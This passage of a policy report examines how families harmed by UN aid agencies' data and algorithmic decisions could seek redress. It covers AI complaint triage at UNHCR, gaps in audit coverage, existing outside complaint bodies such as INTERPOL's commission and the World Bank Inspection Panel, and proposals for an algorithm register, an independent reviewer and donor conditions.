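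The UN has its own judges, but they hear employment disputes. UNHCR staff can go to the UN Dispute Tribunal and then to an appeals tribunal, while WFP and WHO staff can take cases to a tribunal at the International Labour Organization. The clerk dismissed for taking a bribe could ask judges to overturn his dismissal, but the family he cheated could not go to them to recover its money.

Ombudsman offices don't fill this gap. JIU's *Report of the Joint Inspection Unit for 2025 and programme of work* (2026) describes them as part of the UN's internal justice system and credits them with settling workplace conflicts early and cheaply.

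| Route | Who decides | Independent? | Are reasons owed? | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | Agency or charity staff | No | No binding duty | No |
| Aid appeal | Agency staff or a committee | Rarely | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme |
| Data request | UNHCR's data controller first | No | A refusal must be in writing | Under UNHCR's own rules only |
| Inspector General | UNHCR investigators | Of local managers, not of UNHCR | No general duty to explain an aid decision | No, others decide what to do |
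| National court | A judge | Yes | Yes | Only if UNHCR waives its immunity |

The family's chances fall as the reviewer's independence rises. Anyone who could restore the payments this week works for the agencies.

### Is AI already sorting complaints?

Separating complaints from other messages seems like a task well suited to AI at UNHCR's Inspector General's Office. In 2025, the office processed 100,000 communications and found 2,282 complaints among them. *Statement by Mr. Henrik Malmquist, Inspector General a.i* (Malmquist, 2026) reports a 24 percent budget cut and the loss of 13 posts, which left fewer people to read the messages.

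UNHCR has given inconsistent accounts of its use of AI to handle complaints. In July 2025 it wrote that registration and intake of complaints "are being transitioned to a model led by artificial intelligence", and that this had improved efficiency. The same document mentions a "triage and assessment system powered by artificial intelligence" as if it were already running. Eight months later, UNHCR told member states only that the office was "advancing the exploration" of AI to support intake. The complaints chapter of the July 2026 OIOS audit, for which auditors worked at UNHCR until January, doesn't mention AI.

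The most likely explanation is that the office had some AI tool for sorting messages in mid-2025 but never finished moving to AI-led intake. It may also have cut the project back, or described it too confidently the first time. No public evidence shows whether software closes complaints without a person reading them.

Complaints that the software wrongly discards are very hard to find. Suppose 2,300 of 100,000 messages are real complaints and the software discards 5 percent of them, or 115, along with nearly 98,000 messages that it correctly sets aside. If staff reread a random 1,000 of the discarded messages, they would find about one missed complaint. To measure the error rate, they would have to reread many thousands, or test the software on old complaints whose outcome they already know.

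Old complaints are flawed test material. OIOS found that UNHCR's policies define fraud and misconduct inconsistently, which made it unclear how to sort complaints. Software that learned from past sorting decisions would repeat the inconsistencies. It might also mishandle a message like Rahel's, which mentions missing money but doesn't accuse anyone.

Registered misconduct complaints fell by 14 percent between 2024 and 2025. UNHCR had lost about 5,000 staff, and roughly half of all complaints are about its own personnel. The office's helpline was also closed for part of the period. These changes could explain the fall, so it would be a mistake to blame AI. But a filter that discarded too many complaints would also reduce the number registered, so the office should publish what its tool does and how often staff overrule it.

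### Has anyone audited the AI?

Auditors and inspectors don't decide individual cases, so they won't reopen Letay's file. They can establish that an office handles duplicates badly, and their findings might spare later families the same problem.

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services audits UNHCR from inside the UN, and the Board of Auditors, made up of the national audit offices of three member states, checks its accounts from outside. The Joint Inspection Unit also reviews the whole UN system. Executive boards receive the reports and can ask managers to act.

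None of them appears to have published an audit of AI as such. OIOS has looked closely at the databases that feed these systems, including proGres. But the ten most recent audits it listed in October 2026 deal with subjects such as food for peacekeepers, staff recruitment and office closures.

OIOS's closest work is its *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026), which doesn't cover UNHCR or WFP. In it, 37 departments and offices reported 1,217 projects, and the evaluators classed 1.5 percent of them, about 18, as AI-assisted. The true number is probably higher, because they sorted projects by main purpose and a forecasting model could count as data analysis. They also found that most projects lacked structured performance measures and relied on basic usage figures. A chatbot's owner might know, for example, that 4,000 people had used it but not how many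 had received a correct answer.

UNHCR's external auditors covered crisis management, coordination with other agencies and the programme to modernize business software in their reviews for 2024, according to UNHCR's *Annual report of the Independent Audit and Oversight Committee for 2024-2025*. Slides accompanying the UN Board of Auditors' *Audit report on the voluntary funds administered by the UNHCR* (2025) list compliance with the data protection policy as an area for continued work, along with procurement and staffing.

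The Joint Inspection Unit issued six reports in 2025, none of them on AI. It reviewed another new technology, blockchain, in 2020. Two reviews planned for its 2026 work, on digital transformation and data governance, could examine AI.

The closest example is a 2025 review of WFP's AI strategy by the agency's internal auditors. They concluded that its AI governance was broadly in line with that of other UN organizations but behind the private sector in formal structures. Most other UN organizations are still writing their rules, so being in line with them is a low standard. WFP described the review as an advisory assignment, which assesses plans and gives no rating.

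### How much can the auditors cover?

OIOS wants to audit UNHCR's high-risk operations every three years. In the three years to June 2025, it reached 13 of the 24 countries it rated high-risk. It completed 15 assignments in the final year, down from 25 the year before, and cancelled three planned high-risk audits.

UNHCR accepts nearly everything OIOS recommends but is slower to act on it, and the delay can leave records wrong for another year. In June 2025, 42 of the 137 open recommendations (31 percent) were overdue, down from 77 percent two years earlier.

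WFP has even fewer auditors for its workload. After a budget cut that froze 11 posts, it estimated that they would audit a high-risk office or activity every 3.1 years and a low-risk one every 13.7 years. Eighteen country offices had not been audited for more than ten years. An AI model launched in one of those offices today could be retired before the next audit.

The Joint Inspection Unit says it covers 28 organizations with a secretariat of 23 people. UNHCR accepted 69 percent of the recommendations the Unit made between 2017 and 2024 and reports carrying out 93 percent of those. WFP accepted 95 percent and also reports carrying out 93 percent of those it accepted. By these figures, about 64 percent of the Unit's recommendations to UNHCR led to action, compared with nearly 90 percent at WFP. But the organizations report their own progress, and the Unit planned to start its own checks only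 in 2026, reviewing a sample of completed recommendations every five years.

Executive boards have the authority to insist on changes, but not much time. According to UNHCR, its member states considered the external audit, the internal audit, the oversight committee's report and an update on staffing under one agenda item in September 2025. A board can still bring about change if it persists. According to UN Today, the board of UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, set up a working group after a critical inspection in 2019. That led to an independent oversight committee, which began in 2022.

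### Four bodies that hear complaints from outside

Reformers can build on existing complaint procedures. Several organizations that are hard to sue in national courts already let outsiders complain to someone other than the manager who made the decision.

INTERPOL's review body is the most powerful one for an individual. Police forces use INTERPOL's databases to circulate the names of people they want arrested, sometimes for political reasons. Anyone can ask the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, free of charge, whether INTERPOL holds data on them, and can ask for that data to be corrected or deleted. The commission's decisions bind INTERPOL. After accepting a request, the commission has four months to decide on access and nine months to decide on deletion, and it can order temporary measures in the meantime. It handles hundreds of deletion cases a year, and in many of them has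 found that the data broke INTERPOL's rules.

It also has weaknesses. The country that supplied the data can restrict what the applicant sees, so people may have to answer accusations they haven't read. Lawyers complain of delays. Deleting a file at INTERPOL doesn't cancel the national arrest warrant. Nine months would be far too long for Rahel unless the commission's temporary measures included paying the family while it considered the case.

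The World Bank's Inspection Panel, founded in 1993, is suited to harm that affects a group. Two or more people can complain that the Bank harmed them by breaking its own policies on a project it finances. The three panel members cannot work for the Bank afterwards, which removes one reason to please it. The Panel can investigate only if the Bank's board approves, and it can't award compensation. The board decides what happens after an investigation.

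The Panel has received well over 150 complaints and fully investigated a minority of them. Publicity can partly make up for the powers the Panel lacks. In Uganda, residents complained that workers on a Bank-financed road had sexually abused girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015, and the Panel's report the next year found serious failures in supervision. Families that the formula for Jordan's Takaful programme wrongly excluded could also complain to the Panel, but they would have to show that the Bank had broken one of its own policies, not just that the formula was unfair.

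The Red Cross model is the closest to Rahel's situation. The ICRC has a data protection office and a separate commission for people who are dissatisfied with the office's reply. It created both through its own rules, without a new treaty. Little is public about the cases the commission has handled, so the commission is better evidence that an aid organization can set up such a body than that the body works.

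The European Data Protection Supervisor has the strongest powers over an organization as a whole. It can order an EU body to correct, delete or stop using data. In March 2024, it found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules, and it closed the case in July 2025 after the Commission changed its arrangements.

An independent reviewer can enforce the rules it is given, but governments that dislike the result may change those rules. In January 2022, the Supervisor ordered the EU's police agency, Europol, to delete old data on people with no established link to a crime. Within six months, EU lawmakers changed the rules so that Europol could keep much of what it already held.

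### A public register

The cheapest reform would be a public list of the AI systems that affect people. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of their algorithms in 2020. A useful entry for UNHCR's fraud model would give the model's purpose, the decisions it influences, the person responsible for it, the share of its flags that prove wrong, and an address for complaints.

The register should list any system that scores, flags or matches people, whether or not the agency calls it AI. Otherwise it would leave out most formulas that rank households.

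The risk of cheating may justify keeping some weights and thresholds private, but not hiding a tool's existence or its error rate. The security of staff and refugees is a stronger reason for secrecy in a few cases. For example, an armed group could learn from an entry on a model that predicts attacks which villages the UN is watching. The public version could leave out places and data sources, while auditors see the full entry.

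A register would let Rahel, or a lawyer helping her, ask whether the matching system had stopped the money, instead of asking an operator why it hadn't come, though it wouldn't fix Letay's record.

### An independent reviewer for the whole UN

A reviewer modelled on INTERPOL's commission could look at the records of both UNHCR and WFP, order a correction and tell WFP to pay the arrears. None of Rahel's current options can do this. The General Assembly gave the UN's staff a new system of tribunals in 2009, so it could create a reviewer for aid recipients too, at least for the bodies under its authority. WHO would need its own members to agree.

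The number of cases is the hardest practical problem. In 2024, WFP cut a food programme in Lebanon by 33,341 households. If half of them appealed, reviewing the nearly 16,700 cases at two hours each would take about 19 people a full year. INTERPOL's commission never handles a caseload close to this size.

The reviewer would therefore have to be a second stage, for people whose agency had rejected their appeal or failed to answer it within, say, 30 days. It should also be able to take one complaint as a test case. If 3,000 families challenge the same formula, the reviewer could check the formula's error rate once and order WFP to reassess everyone near the cut-off, instead of examining each family's roof. Someone would still have to look at each case of mistaken identity.

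UN organizations could share the cost of a reviewer as they already share the cost of the Joint Inspection Unit, for which WFP paid 22 percent and UNHCR 10.3 percent in 2025. If the reviewer cost $10 million a year, UNHCR would pay about $1 million, or less than 0.03 percent of what it spent in 2025, so cost is a weaker objection than it seems. The main difficulty is that UNHCR and WFP would be paying for the reviewer while closing offices, and families could lose food aid to fund it.

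Political pressure is a more serious objection. The states whose police supply INTERPOL's data also elect the members of its commission, and a reviewer modeled on that commission would be elected the same way. A government that wanted a minority off the refugee register could try to get a friendly candidate elected, and a large donor could threaten to cut its funding after an expensive ruling. Long single terms, a ban on later jobs with the agencies and a budget fixed several years ahead would help, but they wouldn't stop member states from changing the reviewer's powers, as EU lawmakers did with Europol's rules.

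### Donor conditions

Donors could act sooner than the General Assembly. A government that pays for a cash programme could require a working appeals process, a published error rate and a named person who can restore payments. Agencies that depend on voluntary funding would find these conditions hard to refuse.

UN agencies already face many such demands from donors. The Joint Inspection Unit found that donors' reporting and oversight requirements had grown since 2017 despite promises to simplify them, and that governing bodies often couldn't see what agency heads had agreed to. Miranda Hita (2025) examined these demands in *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations*, alongside the UN's single audit principle, under which the UN's own auditors, not each donor's, check its books. If ten donors each defined a wrong decision differently, meeting their requirements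 would take up staff time that should go to correcting wrong decisions. Donor governments also sit on the agencies' boards, where they could publicly agree on one set of requirements.

Donors who ask only about fraud can also make matters worse for people like Rahel, because they encourage an agency to stop payments first and check later. OIOS found that UNHCR had not yet put into effect a statement of how much risk it is willing to accept, so a local manager who keeps paying during a check has little protection if some money goes to the wrong family.

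The invented fraud model used earlier flags 5,850 records, of which 900 are false and 4,950 are honest. If each household receives $100 a month and a check takes a month, continuing to pay them all during the check would send $90,000 to families with false records and $495,000 to honest ones. A donor's written agreement to accept the $90,000 loss would help Rahel's family more than a request for another report.
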